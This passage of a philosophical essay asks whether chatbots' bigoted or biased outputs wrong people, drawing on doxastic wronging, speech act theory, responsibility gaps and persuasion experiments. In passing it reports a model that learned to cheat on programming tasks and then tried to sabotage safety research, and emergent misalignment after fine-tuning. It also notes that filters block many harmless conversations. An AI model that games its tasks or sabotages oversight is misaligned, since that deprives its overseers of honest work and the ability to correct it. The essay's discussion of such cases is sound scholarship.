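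These studies also provide little evidence about whether people regard an offensive machine as defective. The closest measure is whether people want to replace it. Participants in Hidalgo's study were keen to replace the AI writers and artists with humans. Among the Norwegian technology workers, however, the desire to discard a sexist algorithm did not differ significantly from the desire to fire a sexist specialist. That study had only 155 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

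Manoli's results on sabotage are harder to apply, because readers of the story are told that the assistant acted on purpose. People who see a screenshot of a chatbot's insult are not told whether it was deliberate, and they are usually reluctant to assume that a machine meant what it did. One chatbot's hateful answer might therefore damage the reputation of other AIs less than deliberate sabotage would. But if people think that all AIs are alike, they may expect the next chatbot to give the same answer whether or not the first one meant it.

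The evidence is also dated. Joo's data, collected in early 2022, and the experiments by Bigman, Hidalgo, and Maninger and Shank all predate ChatGPT. Participants were mostly imagining hiring software, robots and other machines that few had ever talked to. Today's chatbots have names, speak in the first person and may apologise when someone complains. If that makes them seem to have more of a mind, Joo's results suggest that people will blame them more than they blamed those earlier machines, though perhaps still less than a person.

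Most participants also read about something that had happened to somebody else, whereas a chatbot often insults the person using it. Bigman and colleagues did not study the targets of discrimination, but their large British sample provides some indirect evidence of how targets might react. Men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The difference was smaller among women and narrowly missed statistical significance, so people may be less inclined to excuse a machine that mistreats their own group.

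## Whether a view can wrong someone when no speaker means it

People seem to blame machines less than humans partly because they see less intention behind what machines do. Even if they are right about the intention, a chatbot's insult could still wrong someone. Wronging someone is different from harming them. A tornado that destroys a man's house harms him, but nobody owes him an apology for it, whereas a neighbour who insults him does. Where a chatbot's bigoted remark falls between these cases depends partly on how much intention matters to whether someone is wronged. Some philosophers think it matters very little, because people can wrong one another just by what they believe.

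### Beliefs that wrong people

Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, argue that a belief can itself wrong someone ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). They define a doxastic wrong as a wrong to a particular person that lies in the belief itself, not in anything the believer does before or after forming it, and that depends on what she believes, not on the consequences. In their example, a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months comes home from a reception where someone spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and concludes that he is drinking again. She might apologise for not asking first, or for the look on her face, but her apology would seem incomplete if she still believed he was drinking. Basu and Schroeder take this as evidence that the belief was part of the wrong.

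Their example about race comes from the philosopher Tamar Gendler. John Hope Franklin was a Black member of an elite club in Washington, where another member mistook him for one of the staff. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the mistake had some statistical support. Suppose there were 200 members in the building, two of them Black, and 40 staff, 38 of them Black. Then 38 of the 40 Black people there, or 95 per cent, would be staff, which is stronger evidence than people have for some of their everyday beliefs.

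Basu and Schroeder accept the objection that a belief with good enough evidence behind it wrongs nobody. They think it would not be much of an apology if the wife said she was sorry for her belief although it had met every standard short of being true. But they argue that the amount of evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake, a position philosophers call *moral encroachment*. A probability of 95 per cent may justify believing that it will rain but not that a particular Black man is a waiter. The club member's belief was therefore unjustified as well as wrong. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, considers the harder case of a "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs fit the evidence because the world is unjust. She thinks theories that fault only false or ill-willed beliefs can't explain what this person does wrong.

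Another objection is that people can't choose their beliefs any more than a tornado can choose its path. Someone who sees rain can't help believing that it is raining. Basu and Schroeder reply that beliefs depend on more than evidence. Someone who doesn't care whether Taylor Swift has a dog named Taylor Swift can hear proof that she does without forming any belief about it. Tobacco companies demanded more evidence for the conclusion that smoking causes cancer than for the conclusion that suited them. If self-interest can change how much evidence people demand, moral concern can too.

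Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, admit that the examples are persuasive but reject the theory. Suppose the wife's confidence that her husband is drinking rises from 10 to 80 per cent, but she stops short of concluding that he is. He will still be hurt, and for much the same reason. Moral encroachment doesn't explain this, because it raises the standard of evidence for outright belief but not for degrees of confidence. On a more ambitious theory, she owes him her trust whatever the evidence shows. But she would then have to think something like "the evidence says he is drinking, and I refuse to believe it", which is barely coherent. Enoch and Spectre also doubt that this is what people want. A man under suspicion usually wants his friends to look hard at the evidence and find him innocent, and they cannot owe him that if the evidence points the other way.

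They explain the club example by breaking the inference into steps. It is true that most of the Black people in the building are staff. It follows that a Black person picked at random is probably staff. But it doesn't follow that *this* man probably is, because nobody picked him at random and other facts about him matter. Nor does "probably" justify concluding that he is. Suppose that he is wearing a dinner jacket, as all the members are but only one in 20 of the staff. That describes about 1.9 of the 38 Black staff and both Black members, so the probability that he is staff drops to

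1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 2) ≈ 0.49

The other member only had to look at his clothes. On this account, the belief fails by ordinary standards of evidence, and the moral wrong lies in something closely related to it, such as the racist attitude that made skin colour the only thing the member noticed, or his failure to take more care when a mistake would humiliate someone. Enoch and Spectre add that if a person made the same mistake without any such moral failing, the belief would seem much less immoral.

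### What carries over to a model

A model can store a generalisation, repeat it, or apply it to a person. It stores one when it has learned from its training text that most staff at such clubs are Black. Neither side of the dispute thinks a true statistic wrongs anyone, and people who want to change the club need to know it. Repeating the generalisation in a sentence raises a question about speech. The closest parallel to the club member is a model that applies the generalisation to a person, such as photo software that captions a picture of Franklin "a waiter".

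Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, consider whether such a result could wrong its subject in the way that Basu and Schroeder describe. They count a system as believing something if it tends to reason and act as though that were true, and they think their argument would lose little if the system's state were only "belief-like". Their main example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies. Ma and Valton differ on whether the score itself wronged Borden. One finds it very intuitive that it did, while the other does not if nobody ever acts on the score or makes it known.

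This disagreement is hard to resolve because it rests on intuition. Enoch and Spectre's point about confidence is also a bigger problem here than it is for people, because a risk score is itself a degree of confidence, and moral encroachment offers little account of those. *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* (Marušić and White, 2018) gives another reason for doubt. It traces the sense of being wronged to people's expectations about how they will think of one another. Few people have such expectations of a risk calculator, though some may have them of a chatbot they talk to every night.

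Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, offer a way to criticise the score without deciding whether COMPAS believes anything. They argue that predictive models should meet a standard of justice as well as accuracy, and that this standard of justice is separate from the standards for decisions people make with the model. The engineers who build the model are responsible for meeting it.

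Basu and Schroeder's idea of a higher bar is easy to apply in the same spirit, because a developer can decide how confident software must be before it prints a caption. If the aim is to do more good than harm, it should print one only when its confidence exceeds

harm of a wrong caption ÷ (harm of a wrong caption + benefit of a right one)

If calling a pony a horse is four times as bad as a correct caption is useful, the threshold is 0.8. If calling a Black guest a waiter is 49 times as bad as a correct caption is useful, the threshold is 0.98, so the 95 per cent from the club is not enough. Enoch and Spectre could accept this rule, since they agree that morality governs actions connected with beliefs, and printing a caption is an action. The tornado objection also loses its force, because the developer can choose the threshold even though the software can't.

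### What makes words an insult

The philosophy of language offers a more direct way to judge a sentence that a model produces about someone. J. L. Austin distinguished the words and their meaning, the act a speaker performs in saying them (*illocutionary*), and the effects that follow (*perlocutionary*). If a man shouts "Go back where you came from" at a woman on a bus, the words are about travel, the act is an insult and perhaps a threat, and the effects may include fear. An insult is a *speech act*, something done by saying something, so whether a chatbot can insult anyone depends on what makes words an insult.

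One answer is that whether a view wrongs someone depends on the speaker's intention. Aytekin (2025), in *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?*, holds that an insult requires a purpose to offend, an understanding of what the words mean and a conscious attitude such as contempt. He thinks language models have none of these, so they cannot insult anyone even when they produce insulting words. He cites Austin in support, though Austin put at least as much weight on social convention as on intention.

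The other answer is that convention and effect determine whether a remark is an insult. Suppose someone learning English repeats a slur that he takes for a friendly greeting. On the intention account he has insulted nobody, while on the convention account he has insulted the person he greeted but has a good excuse. The second description seems better, because once he found out, he would apologise for the insult as well as for his poor English. But convention can't be all that matters, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves, and artists put slurs in their work. Effects are an unreliable guide too, since some people take offence at accurate statements.

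The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's theory of discrimination avoids some of these problems. She thinks that treating groups differently is wrong when it demeans people, and that social context determines whether it does. Her example comes from Nelson Mandela, who recalled that South African prisons under apartheid made Black prisoners wear shorts while others had long trousers. Shorts suited the climate, but they marked grown men as boys. The treatment would have been demeaning even if the prisoners had liked the shorts and the officials had meant well. Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, argues that this theory suits algorithms, because people often don't know that an algorithm has sorted them and sometimes nobody intended the result. A learning system can combine harmless-looking data into a demeaning pattern that its developers never planned.

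Hellman also thinks that only someone with power over another person can demean them, which Reinhardt disputes. If Hellman is right, a chatbot's slur in a casual conversation may demean nobody, but the same model demeans people when a landlord uses it to screen tenants.

### Whether a machine can speak at all

Aytekin's argument about insults is a special case of a broader one. To speak is to do something, such as inform, warn or promise. Doing something, unlike merely moving or making a noise, requires an intention. If language models have no intentions, they do not speak, however fluent their output.

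Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, disagree, arguing that artificial speakers can perform speech acts under certain conditions. They imagine a robot police officer that decides whether to fine a speeding driver or let him off with a warning, and they think it performs a speech act when it announces the decision. One test is whether the robot could give a wrong answer on purpose. A human officer might write down the wrong plate number because she misread it or out of spite, but a robot that records the wrong number seems only to have malfunctioned.

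Recent models make this test less decisive. The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research was doing more than making errors. A defender of the argument could reply that training gave the model its goals, whereas a living thing has its own, such as staying alive. But evolution and upbringing gave people many of their goals, so it is unclear why the origin of a goal should matter so much. These doubts count against the claim that no model could ever have intentions, but they give no reason to think that a chatbot means harm when it repeats a slur that was common in its training text.

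McGowan's comparison of hate speech to a "Whites Only" sign at a hotel makes this dispute less important. Austin used *exercitives* to mean speech acts that set rules, such as a referee's ruling, and McGowan counts some hateful remarks among them. She thinks treating such remarks as acts of discrimination makes them easier to regulate, because nobody has to weigh uncertain future harms against the value of speech.

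The sign sets a rule without having any intentions, but only because the hotel put it up. If a passing stranger had taped it to the door, it would have been vandalism, although a Black traveller who saw it might still have turned away. The argument that a chatbot can also enact a rule without intentions therefore works best for one that acts for an institution. If a hotel's booking assistant tells a family that the hotel does not accept Roma guests, it has turned them away, and the hotel has discriminated against them whether or not any manager knew. A general chatbot that makes a hostile remark about Roma people has no such role, so its remark could enact a norm only if ordinary remarks can change what people treat as acceptable.

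That also depends on how people receive the remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a speech act of this kind needs some uptake from its audience, which is one reason the philosopher Quill Kukla doubts that anyone can separate what speech does from what it causes. A chatbot's remark probably ranks no one as inferior if users dismiss it as a glitch, but it may do more than a stranger's remark would if they treat the chatbot as an authority.

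In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich discuss companion apps in which a user, usually a man, chooses a virtual girlfriend's name, looks and personality. She is always available and can never reject him. Holdier and Weirich accept that her individual messages may not be speech, but they argue that the system as a whole is a speaker, and that it ranks real women as inferior by presenting control over a partner as normal. They compare it to racist propaganda, which they consider unjust even if nobody acts on it. An advantage of their approach is that it directs criticism at a company's choices, and they say it helps settle who is responsible. It is less convincing as a claim about what the app expresses about women in general, because a user may see the app as a fantasy with no bearing on anyone real. Holdier and Weirich leave open whether the apps change how men behave.

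### Biased assertions, advice and feelings

Even if chatbots do not strictly speak, people have to judge their output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that the right standard depends on the kind of utterance, and they distinguish five kinds: assertions; directives; expressives, which convey a feeling; performatives, which bring something about, as when a head of state declares war; and commissives, such as promises.

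"Women can't do advanced mathematics" is a biased assertion. It fails because it is false, as the Fields Medal winner Maryam Mirzakhani showed, and anyone can correct it without knowing what produced it.

Advice can be biased without containing any false statements. Suppose a careers chatbot advises a girl with top marks in physics to consider nursing, and a boy with the same marks and interests to consider engineering. Nursing is a good career, and neither answer looks wrong on its own. The advice fails because it doesn't serve the girl's aims, and she is unlikely to discover this unless she sees what the boy was told.

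"I can't stand Muslims" is an expression of feeling. Evaluating it as one seems to presuppose that the chatbot has feelings, which is why Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are wary of letting chatbots say such things, except in some contexts. If the chatbot has no feelings, the sentence misdescribes it, but a Muslim user who complains is objecting to the contempt that the words conventionally express rather than to the inaccuracy. Correcting a fact or giving better advice would not put this right, so the developer has to stop the chatbot from saying it.

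The remaining two kinds matter mainly after a user complains. A chatbot may apologize and promise never to use the word again. The apology is another expressive, and the promise is a commissive that a system with no memory of the conversation can't keep. By Basu and Schroeder's test, a wrong calls for an apology, but the chatbot is the only one apologizing here, and it may not be capable of a real apology.

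### Löhr's dilemma and the candidates for blame

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for a case in which something blameworthy seems to have happened but nobody seems to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias, who probably coined the term in 2004, was writing about learning machines that their makers can't fully control. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots create a new kind of gap. When a person asserts something, she commits herself to it, and her listener becomes entitled to rely on it and to ask for her reasons. She owes these commitments to the listener in particular. A chatbot's assertions seem to create such commitments too, but it is unclear who has to honour them.

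Löhr argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy, like a solicitor whose letter commits her client, does not close the gap. The proxy model does seem to suit a hotel's booking assistant, which deals with guests on the hotel's behalf. But the developer of a general chatbot has not authorised it to state the company's opinion of Muslims, and may reject everything it said. Löhr concludes that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself, which leads to a dilemma: either chatbots do not speak, and people are fundamentally mistaken about what they are reading, or the notion of responsibility must be broadened to include chatbots.

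*Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* suggests that the same output may count as speech for some purposes and not for others, with neither usage more correct. This fits ordinary practice, since a user may argue with a chatbot about immigration as if it were a speaker, then report its answer to the developer as a fault. But it leaves open who should answer the user's complaint.

The system itself is a poor candidate for bearing responsibility. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) quote the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who say the majority view is that present AI systems do not meet the conditions for moral agency. A broader notion of responsibility would not help an insulted user much either. A chatbot can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it when someone refutes it, which is part of honouring an assertion. But it cannot compensate anyone, and it may repeat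 the claim to the next user.

The user is to blame when he sets out to produce the insult. Aytekin argues that someone who uses a model to generate abuse and sends it to others has authored that abuse, and that the model only increases its scale. The people who typed slurs into Tay's "repeat after me" game deserve much of the blame for what it posted. But the user who told Google that he was alone with an African was not trying to get racist advice, and it would be absurd to blame him for the answer.

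A *deployer*, such as a business that builds a product on another company's model, chooses the chatbot's task, its instructions and the people it deals with. It can also test the chatbot for that use. For example, a letting agency could send its screening assistant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the agency never does so and the assistant turns away people with foreign names, the agency is at fault even though it wrote none of the model's code.

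The developer's blame depends on what it knew or could have found out. xAI wrote the old instructions telling Grok not to be afraid to offend, so it could have found them. By contrast, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless facts that fitted Hitler, and a company that had done this by accident before anyone knew of the effect would have had a good excuse. Now that the result is public, a company that fine-tunes a model without testing for such changes has a much weaker excuse, so some responsibility gaps close as knowledge improves.

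Somebody may still owe an apology when nobody is to blame. Basu and Schroeder give the example of a guest who spills red wine on a new white carpet because someone bumped into him. He has an excuse, but he should apologise anyway. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is in much the same position when its chatbot insults a user. It may deserve no blame, but it put the chatbot there and can apologise and repair it. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that disputes about gaps in responsibility partly repeat an older dispute about how much reactive attitudes, such as resentment, matter to responsibility. An insulted user may find nobody suitable to resent, but usually knows which company to ask for an explanation and a remedy.

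### What remains of the charge against a bigot

When people condemn a bigot, they may be objecting to his malice, his hypocrisy, his culpable ignorance or the harm he does. Of these, malice is the hardest to find in a machine. According to Enoch and Spectre, racist attitudes explain much of what seems immoral about racist beliefs, so if a model has no such attitudes, much of that objection doesn't apply to it. An emergently misaligned model behaves as if it were malicious, but that is a reason to resent it only if there is ill will behind the behaviour, which the experiments can't show. A user who coaxes a chatbot into abusing someone can be as malicious as any other bigot.

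Hypocrisy means claiming to hold a standard while exempting oneself from it. A model may generate a statement that it treats everyone equally and then grade two equally good essays differently because of the writers' names. That inconsistency is a serious fault, but it is hypocrisy only if the model was pretending. The charge fits companies better. xAI instructed Grok to seek the truth while also offering it as a conspiracy theorist character, although the company could reply that the character was entertainment.

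When a model repeats a stereotype, the blame for culpable ignorance falls mostly on the people who developed and deployed it. A bigot should have known better because he could have asked, read or listened. A model often contains the facts that refute the stereotype, and will state them if someone asks, but it did not pass up a chance to stop and check. Its developer and deployer could have tested for the stereotype, and they are more culpable the easier that test would have been.

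When no speaker means a view, the strongest remaining charge against it is that it causes harm. Aytekin thinks a slur carries its history whoever or whatever produces it, so people can reasonably take offence at a chatbot's slur, provided they direct their complaint at those who built the chatbot. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that targets of hate speech may change how they behave to avoid more of it, and a user could abandon a useful service for the same reason. A human insult hurts partly because you know another person despises you, and a user who thinks there is nobody behind a chatbot's words may be spared that. But he can dismiss a bigot as one unpleasant man, whereas a chatbot has learned from the writing of millions of people, and he may wonder how many of them agree.

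## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

Holding a chatbot to a stricter standard means calling its words a failure when the same words would be acceptable from a person. A chatbot's remark is easier to forgive because there is no malice behind it, so the case for a stricter standard has to rest on other differences between chatbots and people. Several of these differences are good reasons to ask developers for more care, but fewer of them justify barring a chatbot from opinions that a person may express.

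### A rare remark in a billion conversations

Suppose a chatbot makes an unprompted hateful remark in one conversation in a million. (The numbers here are invented.) In a billion conversations, the expected number of such remarks is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000

A bigot who has 10,000 conversations a year and says something hateful in one of every 20 makes 500 hateful remarks a year. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a year and says something hateful in one of every million makes 1,000, twice as many, although it is 50,000 times less likely to do so in any one conversation. Even if its rate fell to one in a billion, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one hateful remark a year, so "never" is not a realistic standard for a popular product.

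People make a similar argument about slight prejudices. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* (2025) found some modest associations in ordinary language, and warns that even a small bias can influence how people see one another once models repeat it in billions of interactions a day. That could happen, but small effects add up only if they last and are in the same direction.

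The best reply is that this arithmetic compares one person with a system that holds as many conversations as millions of people. If people had held the same billion conversations and made one such remark in every 10,000, they would have made 100,000 such remarks, so the chatbot would be a great improvement. This is a good reply to someone who calls the chatbot more bigoted than people. It is not a good reply to someone who wants the developer to take more care, because a single fix improves every later conversation, and nobody can improve the manners of a million people as easily.

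The harm from a developer's overcaution also grows with scale. Suppose a filter stops all 1,000 hateful remarks in a billion conversations but wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of the harmless conversations. It then causes about a million needless refusals, or about 1,000 for each remark it prevents. That might be worthwhile to prevent death threats, but hardly to prevent mild rudeness.

### A thousand advisers or one

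If 1,000 voters each consult a different adviser before a referendum, and each adviser independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting a crucial fact wrong, the advisers will mislead about 100 voters, with practically no chance of misleading a majority. If all the voters consult one equally reliable adviser, the number misled is still 100 on average, but the adviser misleads either everybody or nobody, so the chance of a misled majority rises to 10 per cent.

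Real chatbots fall somewhere between these cases, since there are several of them and they have much in common. For *n* voters whose advisers each err with probability *p*, let *ρ* be the correlation between any two advisers' errors. The standard deviation of the number of misled voters is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

With 1,000 voters, this figure is about 9 if their advisers are independent and 300 if they all share one. A correlation of 0.1 between the advisers' errors raises the 9 to 95, so having many chatbots to choose from protects voters much less if the chatbots tend to make the same mistakes.

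There is some evidence that different AI models tend to give similar answers. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites a finding that independently trained models respond similarly to open-ended requests. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues put 46 policy questions from an American election survey to 41 models, and all 41 fell on the Democratic side of the scale. They have since updated the study with newer models.

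But people's errors are correlated too. Families, parties and schools pass on their mistakes, and a million readers of one newspaper may all believe the same false report. Readers expect a national newspaper to check its facts more carefully than someone talking in a pub, but they don't expect it to be free of opinions. A shared error is also easier to notice and correct than 100 scattered ones.

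A strict common standard could make the problem worse. If every developer has to suppress the same opinions, the models become more alike, and any mistake in the standard affects all their users. Correlated errors are therefore a reason to want models that are varied as well as carefully built. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) proposes a research agenda for chatbots with several personas, which may differ in bias and in how readily they flatter. It acknowledges that researchers have barely studied whether this would help, and personas that run on one model might share its errors.

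### Whether chatbots change political opinions

Scale and correlation matter more if chatbots change people's minds. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran an early test of this with GPT-3. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant with hidden instructions to suggest text for one side. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The effects were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but even when the assistant contradicted their own opinion, only 30 per cent of people noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

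A larger project with 2,582 participants had similar results on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a 1-to-5 scale, including those who accepted none, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). The researchers' summary, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, adds that the assistant had more influence than the same suggestions shown as static text, and that warning people about its bias did not reduce that influence.

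Conversation can have a similar effect. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it.

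Later experiments tested models instructed to persuade. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point, while training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

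Opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which over 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. However, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025) notes that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. They had also agreed to listen, which voters outside an experiment may not do.

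This supports a stricter standard for machines only if they are more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems moved opinions on British policy by 8.2 points more than members of the public did. They also beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

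The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached for another eight hours. Because a chatbot produces so many factual claims, this is a stronger reason to insist that they are right than to forbid it from giving an opinion.

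#### Leanings that nobody instructed

In all the experiments described so far, the researchers told the model which side to take. A model's own leaning may have less effect. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that three models favoured Joe Biden in conversation, and that 24 per cent of initially neutral participants moved towards him after five exchanges. But the paper describes the link between the models' leaning and this shift as a correlation.

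Aldahoul and colleagues ran a more informative test with 1,523 Americans. For each of four issues, such as gun control, they picked the most liberal and most conservative models they had found. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model for three minutes or not at all. They instructed some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The models told to argue moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points more than the others, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The estimate for those other models was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful, although a smaller one could still matter in a close election.

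This is good news about ordinary chatbots, but it doesn't show that relaxing the standard would be safe. Without instructions, conversations ended on the model's supposed side only half the time, so its leaning hardly showed. Developers train chatbots to be reticent about politics, which gives people little to be persuaded by. If developers let chatbots press their own opinions, the conversations might come to resemble the ones with instructions. A three-minute conversation also can't show the effects of years of daily use.

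The best reply to the influence argument is that persuasion is a normal part of life and often does good. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), talking to a model reduced people's agreement with a misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When the researchers warned people that the model was politically biased, the reduction was only 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, so the warning made people less receptive to a correction. It is unclear why the warning worked here but not with the writing assistant. Perhaps people can discount an argument more easily than words they have partly adopted as their own.

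A chatbot's influence is therefore a strong reason to object to persuasive falsehoods and to a slant that someone has hidden in its instructions. It is a much weaker reason to object to an opinion that the chatbot gives openly to a user who asked for it.

### A maker who could have changed the answer

Unlike a bigoted person, a chatbot has a developer that trained, tested and released it. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three model families before and after post-training, which gives some idea of how much the developer's choices matter. On a scale from −5 (strongly Democratic) to 5 (strongly Republican), the models were mostly near the centre before post-training. Afterwards, all three had moved between 1.0 and 3.4 points and stood close to voters who call themselves strong Democrats. The pattern isn't universal, since Ceron and colleagues found a model that already leaned before post-training.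 But the developer of a model like these three could not fairly say that the model merely reflects the internet.

One reply is that developers do not foresee everything, as the experiments on emergent misalignment show. A better reply is that choosing an opinion is not a fault. A newspaper editor chooses which columns to print, and readers who hate a column blame the editor but do not think the newspaper is broken. Design helps establish who is responsible for an output, but a critic still has to explain what is wrong with the output.

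Forcibly re-educating people to rid them of a foolish opinion would seriously wrong them, because they have an interest in thinking for themselves. If a chatbot has no similar interest, retraining it does it no wrong, so one of the main reasons for tolerating people's bad opinions doesn't apply to it. Any reason to tolerate a chatbot's bad opinions would then have to come from someone else's interests.

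### Citizen, columnist, teacher or civil servant

People hold human speakers to different standards depending on their role. A private citizen may tell anyone that the state should confiscate all inheritances. A newspaper columnist may argue for it in print, since readers expect her to have opinions, but she signs the column and should get her facts right. A teacher may explain the proposal to a class but should not promote it, because the pupils are young, cannot leave and depend on him for their marks. A civil servant who collects inheritance tax may vote for confiscation but should not argue for it to the taxpayers he deals with at work, because they have to deal with him whatever their politics.

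Much of what looks like a double standard for machines may therefore be the standard that people in similar roles already face. Anthropic compares Claude to a civil servant, which fits in one respect, since both serve people with all kinds of views. A chatbot also has some of a teacher's authority. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, 84 per cent of participants who agreed with the writing assistant's output thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and only 15 per cent of those who disagreed with it thought the assistant was not. A chatbot is least like a columnist, because people usually come to it for help with something other than opinions and don't know whose opinions they are getting.

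A civil servant has to be neutral largely because he exercises public power and the people he serves can't go to someone else. Most chatbot users can switch to another chatbot. Strict neutrality is therefore easier to justify when a school or benefits office requires people to use a particular chatbot than when they choose one themselves. If a user has deliberately chosen a satirist or debating partner, the chatbot should have roughly as much freedom as a columnist.

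The civil servant can also argue about inheritance as a citizen after work. A chatbot has no time outside its role, so a strict role never lets it express an opinion. The chatbot may lose nothing by this, but the people who would have listened still could.

### Mill's reasons for tolerating unpopular opinions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic account of what listeners lose when an opinion is silenced. Mill argued that nobody should silence an opinion, by law or by social pressure, even if only one person holds it. The opinion may be true, and whoever suppresses it assumes they cannot be wrong. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks. And if the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never hear anyone dispute it will hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means.

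These reasons all concern listeners. Mill thought silencing an opinion robs those who reject it even more than those who hold it. The source of the opinion makes no difference to listeners. A chatbot's argument for confiscating inheritances might be right, and if it is wrong, a user who works out why will understand the case for inheritance better.

Mill also defended free speech for the speaker's sake. He thought the freedom to express an opinion almost as important as the freedom to think it, and he counted developing one's own character as part of well-being. A person who has to hide their convictions is worse off even if nobody would have listened. This argument gives a chatbot a claim to speak only if it has convictions and well-being of its own.

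Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them and defends them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. A chatbot can set out the arguments very well, but it is doubtful whether it believes them. A sincere dissenter also shows that a thoughtful person can live by an unpopular opinion. Chatbots are therefore an imperfect substitute for human dissenters, which gives people who agree with Mill more reason to protect those dissenters.

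Mill's reasons support access to unpopular opinions, and a chatbot can provide that without endorsing them. A chatbot that makes the best case for confiscation when someone asks, without taking a side, gives listeners most of what he wanted. One that refuses gives them none of it, and one that flatters users may be worse, because it makes them more confident in opinions they haven't tested. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' beliefs and opinions almost 50 per cent more than other people judging the same situation did, and users trusted and preferred those chatbots.

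Even Mill thought that what people may say depends on the circumstances. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish a man who says so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Likewise, a chatbot could include the claim in an essay on grain prices but should not offer it to a user who says he is on his way to a dealer's house.

### The right to receive information

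If the interests at stake are the listeners', they may have a right to hear what a chatbot would say without restrictions. Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, makes this argument in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He imagines two laws. One bans the sale of chatbots that fail safety tests, for instance because they encourage self-harm or generate dangerous conspiracy theories. The other bans the sale of any chatbot unless its developer can show that it has no political bias and presents a range of views on controversial issues.

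Brown doubts that chatbots have a moral right to free speech, since they may lack consciousness, which moral rights seem to require. He leaves open whether training a chatbot counts as expression by the company. But users clearly have rights, and many accounts of free expression include a right to seek and receive information. A law restricting what chatbots say could violate that right even if it let users type whatever they liked.

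Brown then shows that the same right can support regulation. He draws on the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who bases the right on two democratic interests that each citizen has: being well informed, and having well-informed fellow citizens, so that they do not support harmful policies. Both laws violate the right if the government serves these interests best by staying out, but if it has a duty to help people become well informed, it may be obliged to pass laws like these. Brown does not choose between the two readings.

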